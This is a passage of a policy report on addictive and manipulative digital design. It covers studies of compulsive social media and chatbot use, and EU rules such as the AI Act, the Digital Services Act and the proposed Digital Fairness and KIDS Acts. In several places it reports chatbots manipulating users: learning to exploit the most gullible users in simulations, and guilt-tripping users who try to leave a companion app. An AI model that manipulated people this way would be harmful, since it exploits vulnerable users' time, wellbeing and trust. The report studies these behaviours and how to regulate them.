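Other features have the opposite effect. The cards in the control group were also one-sided, so the odds ratios measure only how much more effect a chatbot had than biased written material. If 20% of people would have flipped their belief after reading something balanced, the 46% in the policy studies would be 26 points above that baseline, instead of 15 points above the cards. A group that talked to a chatbot with no hidden goal would have separated the effect of the goal from the effect of having a conversation.

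These experiments also tested only short exposure, whereas people talk to some companion apps every day for months. The effect of a single conversation fades, but repeated conversations might renew it or lead a user to trust the chatbot more.

Averages can hide serious effects on a few people. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to target the 2% of users who were easiest to exploit. Suppose a real chatbot did the same, and the share of those users who reversed their belief rose from 30% to 90%. The share among all users would rise by only 1.2 percentage points, far too little to detect with about 500 people in each group. Recruiting enough vulnerable people to study them separately would make the effect easier to detect but also put them at risk.

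Because of the same ethical limit, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a choice between two options, neither of which was clearly bad for them. Each fund and supplement had real advantages, and the chatbot's goal could be to promote either one. An experiment can include a plainly worse option, like the overpriced hotel in the AI Watchdog study, only if nobody bears the consequences of choosing it. No study of this kind can directly test for the "significant harm" in EU law.

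Researchers could avoid some of this problem by removing manipulation instead of adding it. Piccardi and colleagues did something similar when they moved hostile political posts far down people's feeds. A company could likewise turn off its companion app's pleading replies to goodbyes for a random half of users. The other half would see only what the app already shows everyone. Researchers could then compare the two groups' sleep, spending and mood some months later, but the company would have to agree to the experiment and to publishing the results.

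## How can compulsive use be told from use that people want?

Time spent in an app is ambiguous evidence that people want to use it, because they may also keep using it out of habit or because they can't make themselves stop. Suppose a company turns off its companion app's pleading replies for half its users, and those users then spend ten minutes less a day in the app. They may have lost time they enjoyed or escaped time they had been trying to avoid, and the usage log would look the same either way.

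Economists have a definition of addiction that doesn't depend on a medical diagnosis. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes two components. One is habit formation, where using something more today leads a person to use it more later. The other is a self-control problem, where people intend to cut down but don't follow through. Habit formation can be harmless, since someone who learns guitar from videos may get more out of them each week. But when a person also has a self-control problem, habit formation makes their overuse grow.

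For example, suppose half an hour of videos at midnight is worth 10 points to a woman, and the resulting tiredness would take away 12 points the next day. In the afternoon she counts both in full and plans to go to bed. At midnight the videos are immediate and the tiredness is hours away, so she counts the tiredness at only 70%, or 8.4 points, and keeps watching. A feed scored on watch time gets a higher score when she does. Her afternoon plan is a kind of meta-preference, and it seems easier to defend than the conspiracy theorist's earlier judgement, because she comes back to it every day.

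Researchers use several measures to separate wanted from unwanted use, and each has its own weakness:

| Measure | Question it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Do people say they want this content? | They may give the answer that makes them look good |
| Regret | Do they wish afterwards that they had stopped sooner? | Some people feel guilty about any leisure |
| Willingness to pay for limits | Will they give up money to restrict their own later use? | It misses people who don't realise they have a problem |
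| Use after a feature is removed | Do they use the app less, and do they want the feature back? | It needs the company's help or special software |
| Clinical scale | Do they report loss of control and harm to sleep, work or relationships? | The result depends heavily on the cut-off |

### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott et al., 2022) measured both components in a 2020 experiment. About 2,000 American adults, recruited through Facebook adverts, installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

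To measure habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less per day than the control group. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still using them 12 minutes less per day.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for it, because it can only stop them from doing something they might later choose.

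The researchers then fitted an economic model to these results. They estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is about twice the reduction that the limits achieved, so the figure depends partly on the model's assumptions. The estimated effect also varied a lot between people, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%.

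The experiment is old, and short videos have become far more popular since. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys guided people through setting limits, and that offering the tool alone would probably have had less effect. The participants weren't representative of American adults, although reweighting to match the population made the estimate larger. The study included nobody under 18.

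Even if 31% is about right, it doesn't follow that social media makes people worse off overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the excess use costs American users about $20 billion a year, but cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion to its users. Using the apps less also brought only modest benefits. The paid group's overall wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary). They found it easier to concentrate, but the effects on happiness, depression and anxiety weren't statistically significant.

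### Asking people what they want to see

The phone experiment treated each app as a whole. To find out whether people want what a feed picks for them, researchers can ask about individual posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and rated each one on whether they wanted to see more like it.

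Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but they rated the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 SD lower. The ranked feed also contained angrier tweets and more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's internal tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so people seem to have spent more time there while wanting the tweets only slightly more.

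This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference can diverge, especially on politics. It isn't direct evidence of compulsion, because someone can want to see every tweet in a session and still regret the hour it took. Stated preferences also have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's own ratings, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, though, and a platform with millions might find some civil ones from opponents.

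Newer work suggests that some kinds of engagement are better evidence of what people want than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm favoured from those accounts tended slightly to conflict with those values (−0.15).

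Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, while replies matched them poorly and, for Democrats, ran slightly against them. People often reply to posts they object to, and X's ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a feedback loop, but they haven't tested it causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. If they are right, a company could bring its feed closer to what users value by changing how it weights these signals, without surveying anyone.

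### Regret and reminders

Regret applies to a whole session, so it can reveal a problem that ratings of single posts miss. Some participants interviewed for *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) said they knew they had gone on too long but couldn't stop, including one who kept scrolling with a deadline approaching. Others lost track of time and noticed only afterwards. A clock on the screen might help the second group, but it is less likely to help the first, who already knew they had gone on too long.

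Studies of regret can easily exaggerate how common it is. *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) tested ways of interrupting infinite scrolling, and accepted only people who said they regretted some of their scrolling. Of the 460 who registered, 316 were eligible and 72 completed the week-long study. Selecting people who report regret makes sense for testing a remedy, but the sample can't be used to estimate how common regret is among users in general.

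Another approach is to interrupt people and time how long they take to stop. In a seven-day study of 104 people, *Can't Stop* (2026) compared an ordinary reminder with two gradual interruptions, one that used vibration and one that covered the screen with spots. Both interruptions grew stronger over 3 minutes 31 seconds, the average time people in earlier research had taken to stop after a reminder.

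Someone who stops immediately had probably lost track of time, but someone who carries on might be enjoying the video or struggling to put the phone down, so researchers would still need to ask about regret.

A short enforced wait could help distinguish compulsive use from use that people want. If temptation fades quickly, a person who still wants more after a wait is more likely to be making a considered choice. In the 2020 experiment, some participants who reached their own limit could extend it immediately, while others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes or couldn't extend it at all. Allcott and colleagues are now using these data to study which delay works best.

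### What questionnaires can diagnose

Clinical scales cover symptoms such as failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep and harm to work. The results depend greatly on which symptoms count. In the 2020 survey, 84% of participants often or always had at least one sign of "moderate" addiction, and 41% had at least one sign of "severe" addiction. But the moderate signs included checking the phone immediately after waking, which over 70% of participants did, and many of them may have been turning off an alarm.

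Stricter definitions require both a loss of control and damaging consequences. In *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features*, Wilkins (2026) reports a *Lancet Psychiatry* paper's estimate that over 10% of the world's population has problematic internet use in roughly this sense. This figure includes gambling, shopping and gaming, so it can't be compared directly with figures for social media.

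Psychiatrists recognise some addictions that involve no drug. The DSM-5, the main American diagnostic manual, includes gambling disorder, and the World Health Organization's manual has included gaming disorder since 2019, as Flayelle, Brevers and colleagues note in *A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours*. The DSM-5 doesn't include social media addiction, and researchers still disagree about how to define it.

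### Four weeks with a chatbot

Chatbots raise the same problem, because a long conversation may comfort a lonely person or take the place of seeing friends. Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI studied this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), with 981 adults who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic the participant liked).

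The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it) and problematic use. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start.

However, the study didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so the chatbot may have made heavy users lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have used it more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did socialising. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the time of year.

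In the randomised comparisons, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, at the same level of daily use, although the differences were small and faded with heavier use. Personal conversations, the kind most like those with a companion app, led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

The qualification "at the same level of daily use" matters because people talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and typed for 4.4. If longer use causes dependence, the voice could increase dependence by keeping people talking, and a comparison that holds time constant would leave that effect out. A company deciding whether to offer the voice would need to know its total effect.

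Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the study required, and most had never used a companion app. The results may therefore be weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. A stronger study would include a group without a chatbot and randomly vary how much the other participants could use one.

### Testing features one at a time

None of these studies shows that infinite scroll or autoplay causes compulsive use. The 2020 experiment limited use of entire apps, and much of the other evidence is correlational. *ADDICT* (Wiesböck, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes such features as "associated with" compulsive and addiction-like use. Such a correlation could arise because people who already spend hours on an app see more of its features.

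*Addictive online design* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews the common features of such design, the psychology behind them, the risks to wellbeing and how well policy measures work. It also covers gaps and points of debate. Flayelle and colleagues call research on how design features influence users important but underdeveloped.

Experiments have found evidence of unwanted use for some features. De Freitas and his co-authors found that manipulative replies to users' goodbyes kept them talking without adding to their enjoyment, and those who stayed often repeated that they wanted to leave. This evidence is fairly direct, but it covers only a minute or so of use.

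Researchers can also isolate the effect of feed ranking. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people continued to enjoy the platform. This suggests that a feed can drop some engaging material without making people like it less, but the experiment didn't test whether they found it easier to stop using it.

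Testing one feature at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination. An article on the EU's rules, Tech Policy Press' *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, argues that addictive design is better understood as a configuration of the whole service. Suppose an app has infinite scroll and autoplay, and a test finds these average minutes of daily use:

| | Autoplay on | Autoplay off |
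|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll on | 60 | 57 |
| Infinite scroll off | 58 | 40 |

Removing autoplay alone saves 3 minutes, and removing infinite scroll alone saves 2. Removing both saves 20, because either feature is enough to keep the videos coming. Testing each feature separately would have made both look almost harmless. Researchers can avoid this by testing all four combinations, but the number of versions doubles with each extra feature, so five features would need 32.

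### Is "addiction" the right word?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, thinks lawmakers have gone well beyond the evidence. Its statement (ITIF, 2026) responded to the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, which *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes as one of two recent proposals that use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions. ITIF argues that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows that the features described as addictive cause addiction. It adds that defining addictive features as those that lead to "compulsive" or "excessive" use is circular, since the same could apply to books and television.

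Regulators have mostly made a different claim, one that doesn't require a diagnosis. In its preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026, the European Commission argued that constantly rewarding users with new content can increase the urge to keep scrolling, which may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026). The Commission also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

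ITIF is right that the word "addiction" suggests more than the evidence supports, since the studies described here don't establish that any single feature causes a clinical disorder. But its comparison with books and television is weaker, because researchers can test whether people want help to limit each activity. In the 2020 survey, the activities with which people most often reported self-control problems included social media, smartphones, diet, exercise and saving money, but not television. Use can also be harmful without being a recognised disorder, for example if it makes someone lose an hour's sleep every night.

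Allcott and colleagues propose calling a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and engaging if they would choose to keep it. A platform could test this by turning off autoplay for a random group of users for a month, then letting everyone choose whether to have it on the following month. The trial month matters because people may not know whether they would miss autoplay until they have tried the app without it.

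If the group without autoplay used the app less, slept better and mostly chose to leave it off, regulators would have strong evidence of harm to self-control without mentioning addiction. If people wanted autoplay back and their sleep and mood hadn't changed, ITIF's view that it is simply engaging would have much more support. A mixed result is also quite likely, given how much people differed in the 2020 experiment. Most users might want autoplay while a minority slept much better without it, which would favour an easy way to turn it off over a ban.

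Showing that a feature causes a clinical disorder would take a larger and longer trial, with clinicians assessing participants who don't know which version is suspected of causing harm. Suppose 10% of users would meet the criteria for a disorder with autoplay and 8% without it. Researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size would be expensive for a university but small for a platform with tens of millions of users, and companies may already have run the shorter tests.

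Choosing in advance is a less useful test for children. Allcott and colleagues point out that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, so they may show little interest in limits even if they are struggling. Researchers would need to rely more on adolescents' sleep, concentration and schoolwork than on what they say they want.

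## Which design strategies are prohibited, and how are the bans worded?

Lawmakers who want to stop companion apps from making users feel guilty for saying goodnight could define the ban by the company's intent, the technique it uses, the effect on users, or a list of specific designs. The choice determines what an inspector has to prove and how a company could obey the wording while changing little.

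### Four ways to word the same ban

| Wording | Example of a ban | Evidence an inspector needs | Complying in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| By intent | No replies meant to stop users from leaving | Internal documents, and the reward that developers chose for training | Reward "user satisfaction", but measure it by session length |
| By technique | No appeals to guilt | A sample of replies, and a shared definition of guilt | Make users curious instead |
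| By effect | No replies that keep users longer than they want to stay | A control group, and a measure of what users want | Spread the pressure over many features, each with an effect too small to detect |
| By named design | No mention of the companion's feelings after a farewell | A transcript | Mention the feelings just before the user usually leaves |

A ban that depends on intent works poorly for machine learning, although it matches the everyday idea of wrongdoing. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to exploit gullible users without being told to, so the developers' emails would have contained no evidence of intent.

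An inspector can enforce a ban on a technique by checking only the system's output, but a company can comply by switching to another technique. For example, it could replace guilt trips with cliffhangers, which held people for longer in the experiment by De Freitas and his co-authors, and it would probably gain from the change.

A ban on effects is harder to get around, but enforcing it requires an experiment, and a company may not know whether a new feature is legal until it has tried it on people. California's privacy law takes this approach to consent. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count, and an interface can be a dark pattern if it substantially impairs people's choices, even if the designer didn't intend that.

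Bans that name specific designs are the easiest to enforce, since a screenshot may be enough to prove a violation. They also give companies the clearest warning. But designers can invent new versions faster than legislators can amend a list, so most laws combine several wordings.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

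- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

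The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on these conditions in February 2025. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the conditions mean.

The condition that a system be placed on the market, put into service or used is usually easy to prove. It covers both the company that develops a chatbot and a company that builds it into a product.

The condition about techniques is easier to meet than its wording suggests. "Subliminal" covers techniques such as flashing images too quickly for people to notice. Under the guidelines, a technique can count as "purposefully" manipulative without human intent if it objectively aims to undermine a person's autonomy, including when the system picked it up in training. The Act's recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) add that a provider need not have intended the harm, so a company whose chatbot learned to manipulate people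 from their thumbs-up ratings could not use lack of intent as an excuse.

The distortion condition joins intent and effect with "or", so a regulator can prove whichever is easier. The evidence could be an internal memo that shows the objective or an A/B test that shows the effect. The ban also requires that people take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, which is the induced shift in legal language, so the regulator needs a baseline too.

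Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The regulator must also show a plausible causal link from the technique, through the distorted decision, to the harm.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. To apply the ban, a regulator must also show a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

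The European Parliament and the Council, which negotiated amendments to the Act in 2026, both proposed a further ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. That addition doesn't change the clauses on manipulation.

### Would a companion chatbot break it?

A hypothetical companion app for adults answers a third of farewells by claiming to need the user. These replies keep users 26 seconds longer than neutral ones do, the same difference that De Freitas and his co-authors found in their study.

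| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Evidence | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI system on the EU market | The app is on sale there | Met |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | A sample of 200 replies to farewells | Probably met |
| Distorted decision | Users stay 26 seconds longer than the control group | Disputed |
| Significant harm | 26 seconds of lost time | Not met |

The company would dispute the claim of distortion by pointing out that users can easily recognise a guilt trip, and that some stay only to argue with it. Even if that failed, the company would probably win on the question of harm.

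The verdict could change if a six-month trial found that users who got these replies slept an hour less each night than users who didn't. The harm would then be far more serious, and the trial would also provide most of the evidence that the replies caused it. But outsiders can't easily run such a trial, and a company that fears the result has little reason to run one.

The user's age also matters. If the app targeted 12-year-olds, a regulator could use Article 5(1)(b) and would not have to argue about whether the guilt trip was visible, though it would still have to prove significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) is much less help for a lonely adult, even though the app sells company. Loneliness isn't on its list of vulnerabilities, and the guidelines generally treat it as falling outside "social or economic situation" because anyone can be lonely. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI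 Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that legislators didn't have people who form relationships with chatbots in mind when they wrote the Act.

### Small harms to many people

Critics object that "significant harm" leaves out small harms to many people. Suppose an app delays a million users by one minute a day. Each of them loses about six hours a year, which few judges would call significant, but together they lose about six million hours.

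The Act's recitals partly answer this objection by recognising that harm can accumulate over time. A user who loses an hour every evening might therefore count as significantly harmed after a few months. The guidelines also list scale as a factor, but it remains unclear whether trivial losses across many users can add up to significant harm.

Defenders of the threshold reply that a wider ban would catch ordinary persuasion. A charity's chatbot that describes a hungry child, or an advert that makes shoes look glamorous, may change a decision by partly non-rational means. Without the harm condition, a regulator might have to decide which such appeals impair people's reasoning "appreciably". The recitals already contain wording meant to protect common, lawful advertising practices.

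This reply works well against a ban on any influence with a large enough effect, but less well against a ban on techniques that are dishonest in themselves. Shops can sell shoes without fake deadlines, so lawmakers can ban fake deadlines without measuring how much harm each one does.

US law also shows that a rule can count small harms without banning persuasion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, has accepted since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be a "substantial injury". To call a practice unfair, the FTC must also show that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Under this test, the fake deadline would probably count as unfair, but the charity appeal probably wouldn't.

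### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Another EU ban, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, requires no proof of significant harm. It forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The wording refers to both techniques and effects, but not to intent.

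However, the ban covers only online platforms, meaning services that store users' content and share it with the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. It doesn't cover a shop that sells only its own goods or a companion app in which people talk privately to software.

Article 25 also excludes any practice already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (the EU's main consumer law since 2005) or by EU data protection law. These laws cover many of the best-known dark patterns, such as false "only two left" messages on marketplaces (consumer law) and consent banners that hide the refusal button (data protection law). Article 25 applies mostly to the remaining practices, such as a social network pestering people to change a setting when no sale or consent to data use is involved. Even then, lawyers can argue about whether consumer law applies.

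In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), writes that consumer law often already prohibits the excluded designs. She says they have continued to spread because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments.

### The Digital Fairness Act: a general ban

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would fill much of this gap. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which is based on the published text, the Act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the law would apply 12 months after it came into force.

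Article 10(1) forbids traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. Much of this comes from Article 25, but Article 10(1) covers every trader with an online interface and omits Article 25's exclusion for practices covered by consumer law.

The word "likely" should also make a case easier to prove. An inspector could rely on an experiment with volunteers, or perhaps on expert judgement, without having to find a customer whom the interface misled.

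Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would also count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". In an app that sells attention, a reply that delays someone's departure could then distort their economic behaviour even if they never pay anything.

The invented companion app would therefore face much more legal risk under Article 10 than under the AI Act, because 26 extra seconds might be enough for a breach. Its lawyers might argue that a chatbot's reply is content and that Article 10 covers only the interface around it. That argument seems weak when the conversation is the whole product, but a court would probably have to settle it.

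Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission, in its impact assessment, estimates the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of losses to consumers each year, including the value of their time. This is only about €30 for each of the EU's 450 million consumers, which suggests that small individual harms can add up to a large total.

Some academics had asked for a still wider rule. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. In a policy brief, the DSA Observatory (2026) proposed that consumer law cover every influence, design and interaction that people encounter online, and treat the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a breach of a trader's professional duties. Such a rule could cover a feed that manipulates people through the order and timing of harmless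 videos. It would also leave companies less certain about where ordinary recommendation stops being lawful.

Sibony and colleagues welcome much of the proposed Digital Fairness Act but criticise its scope and coherence. They call the title a misnomer because the text would also govern offline commercial practices. Offline traders could easily assume that a "digital" act doesn't apply to them. Sibony and colleagues suggest "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" instead.

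### The blacklist

A new part of the proposal's Annex I lists deceptive designs that are unfair in all circumstances. An inspector who finds one doesn't need to show that it was likely to manipulate anyone.

Much of the early press coverage relied on drafts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, takes the figure of ten banned designs from Euronews, whose journalists saw the text before publication. Stanciuc's examples are false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Domínguez de Olazábal, writing two days after publication, also counts ten, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Commission's announcement mentions false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

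Even when a ban names a specific design, a screenshot may not be enough to show a violation. An inspector who sees "only two left" needs the shop's stock records to know whether the claim is false. Nagging is easier to check, because the inspector can use a test account to refuse an offer and count how many times it reappears.

A list of banned practices can also be too broad, as the ban on nagging shows. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objects that the ban on repeatedly prompting people to reconsider could cover reminders to turn on two-step login or check a security warning. Peters (2026) sets out this and other industry complaints in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*. The objection is reasonable, but an exception for genuine security prompts would deal with most of it.

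A company could comply with the letter of the ban by replacing "only two left" with "selling fast", which is too vague to disprove. Under the proposal, the general ban in Article 10(1) would still apply to the new wording, and Article 10(3) would let the Commission add designs to the list or modify existing ones by delegated act. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes itself, under powers that Parliament and the Council have given it and can revoke. Under the 2005 directive, only the full legislature could change the list.

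Sibony and colleagues support delegated acts but want them to cover the whole blacklist, not just its digital section, because shops can invent new tricks offline too. EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a legal objection that a power to ban new practices outright might come close to that limit.

The Commission could investigate widespread cross-border infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. National authorities handling cross-border cases would have to be able to fine a company at least 4% of its turnover in the countries concerned.

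### An off switch for addictive features

The proposal mostly requires a user control for addictive features instead of banning them. Article 17 lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (rewards for using a service on consecutive days) and certain AI interactions as examples of features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Stanciuc describes the duty as letting users disable features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would do so.

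The phrase "reasonably foresee" matters because it means companies gain no advantage by not writing things down. If a company's own tests showed that streaks made people open the app at 3 a.m., it couldn't easily claim that the effect was unforeseeable. But the phrase could also discourage companies from running such tests, unless regulators treat a failure to test as evidence against them.

Domínguez de Olazábal mainly objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies deliberately design and test. She compares the likely result to cookie banners, where companies made the choice so tedious that people came to resent the privacy rules. The Commission considered turning off attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Yet 58% of the consultation respondents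 who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in.

The 58% is weak evidence of what the public wants, because people who answer consultations choose to take part, and the figure leaves out those who opposed action. The point about defaults is stronger. People often keep whatever setting they start with, and someone who can't stop watching at midnight is unlikely to go looking for a menu. Turning autoplay off by default would inconvenience people who like it, but only once if they could turn it on with a single tap.

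A company could technically comply with Article 17 by placing the switch six menus deep, or by turning autoplay back on after every update. Article 29 is meant to prevent this. According to Sibony and colleagues, it bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness. An inspector could compare the number of taps it takes to turn a feature off and on, and check whether the setting persists through a month of updates. More subtly, an app could make manual scrolling slow and jerky once autoplay is off, so that users turn it back on. The inspector would then have to show that the poor performance wasn't an ordinary fault.

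Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some features covered by Article 17 might already be unlawful under the bans on manipulative interfaces and unfair practices, even if users can turn them off. She wants the text to make clear that offering an off switch is no defence to manipulation.

Some accounts of the provision on AI predate the published text. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports on the leaked draft, describes rules for AI systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong interaction. Domínguez de Olazábal's later account of the published Article 17 refers more loosely to "certain AI interactions". A companion chatbot that acts hurt when its user says goodnight seems to fit both descriptions, but a homework chatbot that ends every answer with another question might fit only the looser one.

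In either case, the remedy in Article 17 would be a switch that lets an adult turn off the companion's needy behaviour. A lonely person who had come to value being needed might not want to use it, so a regulator who thought the replies manipulative would do better to use Article 10.

### Who counts as vulnerable?

The proposal also rewrites the test for vulnerable consumers, who get extra protection when a company's practices target them. The new test covers disability, age, credulity and any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgement. Unlike the AI Act's list, it could include severe loneliness or a recent bereavement.

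Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the test is too strict, because exhaustion or money worries can change how anyone responds to pressure, and companies can infer such states from behaviour. CCIA Europe thinks it is too vague. The test would apply where a platform could reasonably foresee the vulnerability, and Peters warns that companies might have to monitor users and process sensitive data to find out who is in distress.

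Both concerns have some force, but many engagement-ranked feeds and companion apps already collect this sort of information to keep people using them. A rule could forbid the companies that run them to use signs of distress to time offers, and it wouldn't have to make them collect more data. Similarly, under the proposal's rules on personalised adverts and prices, traders don't have to process extra data to identify minors or vulnerable people. The impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal's relevant article covers only minors and sensitive types of data.

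### Is there already enough law?

Before the proposal existed, Apple, Google and TikTok all told the Commission their main objection, that existing EU law already addressed these harms (Goutbeek, 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). Peters adds that the new rules would overlap with the Digital Services Act and data protection law, and that several national and EU authorities would oversee very similar practices. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape* stresses that the burden would fall on any business that sells to consumers online, not only on the largest platforms. ITIF disputes the whole category of addictive design and expects arbitrary and inconsistent enforcement.

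The rules do overlap. One autoplay setting on a social network could fall under Article 17, the proposed rules for children, and the Digital Services Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, which the Commission is already using against TikTok. Companies would benefit greatly from knowing which authority goes first. But the claim that existing law is sufficient is harder to accept, because Article 25 leaves out so much and the AI Act sets such a high threshold. Companion apps in particular are covered by neither.

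### The KIDS Act and emotional dependency

The Commission proposed a separate law for children, the EU KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

Article 14 applies to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. As Roeingh explains, providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small companies, monitor them afterwards. Social networks and games could not switch an embedded chatbot on automatically or display it prominently.

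The ban on simulated relationships combines a technique with an effect, and both are difficult to prove. A chatbot can seem like a friend without calling itself one, so a company could remove the word "friend" and keep the constant sympathy. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but over several months the child may come to depend on the companion. An inspector would need long records of conversations and some measure of dependency, and even the four-week study by Fang and colleagues didn't establish whether heavy use was a cause or a symptom.

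Providers would face the same problem earlier, since they must judge before release what is "likely" to happen. A small company exempt from monitoring might never find out that it had judged wrongly.

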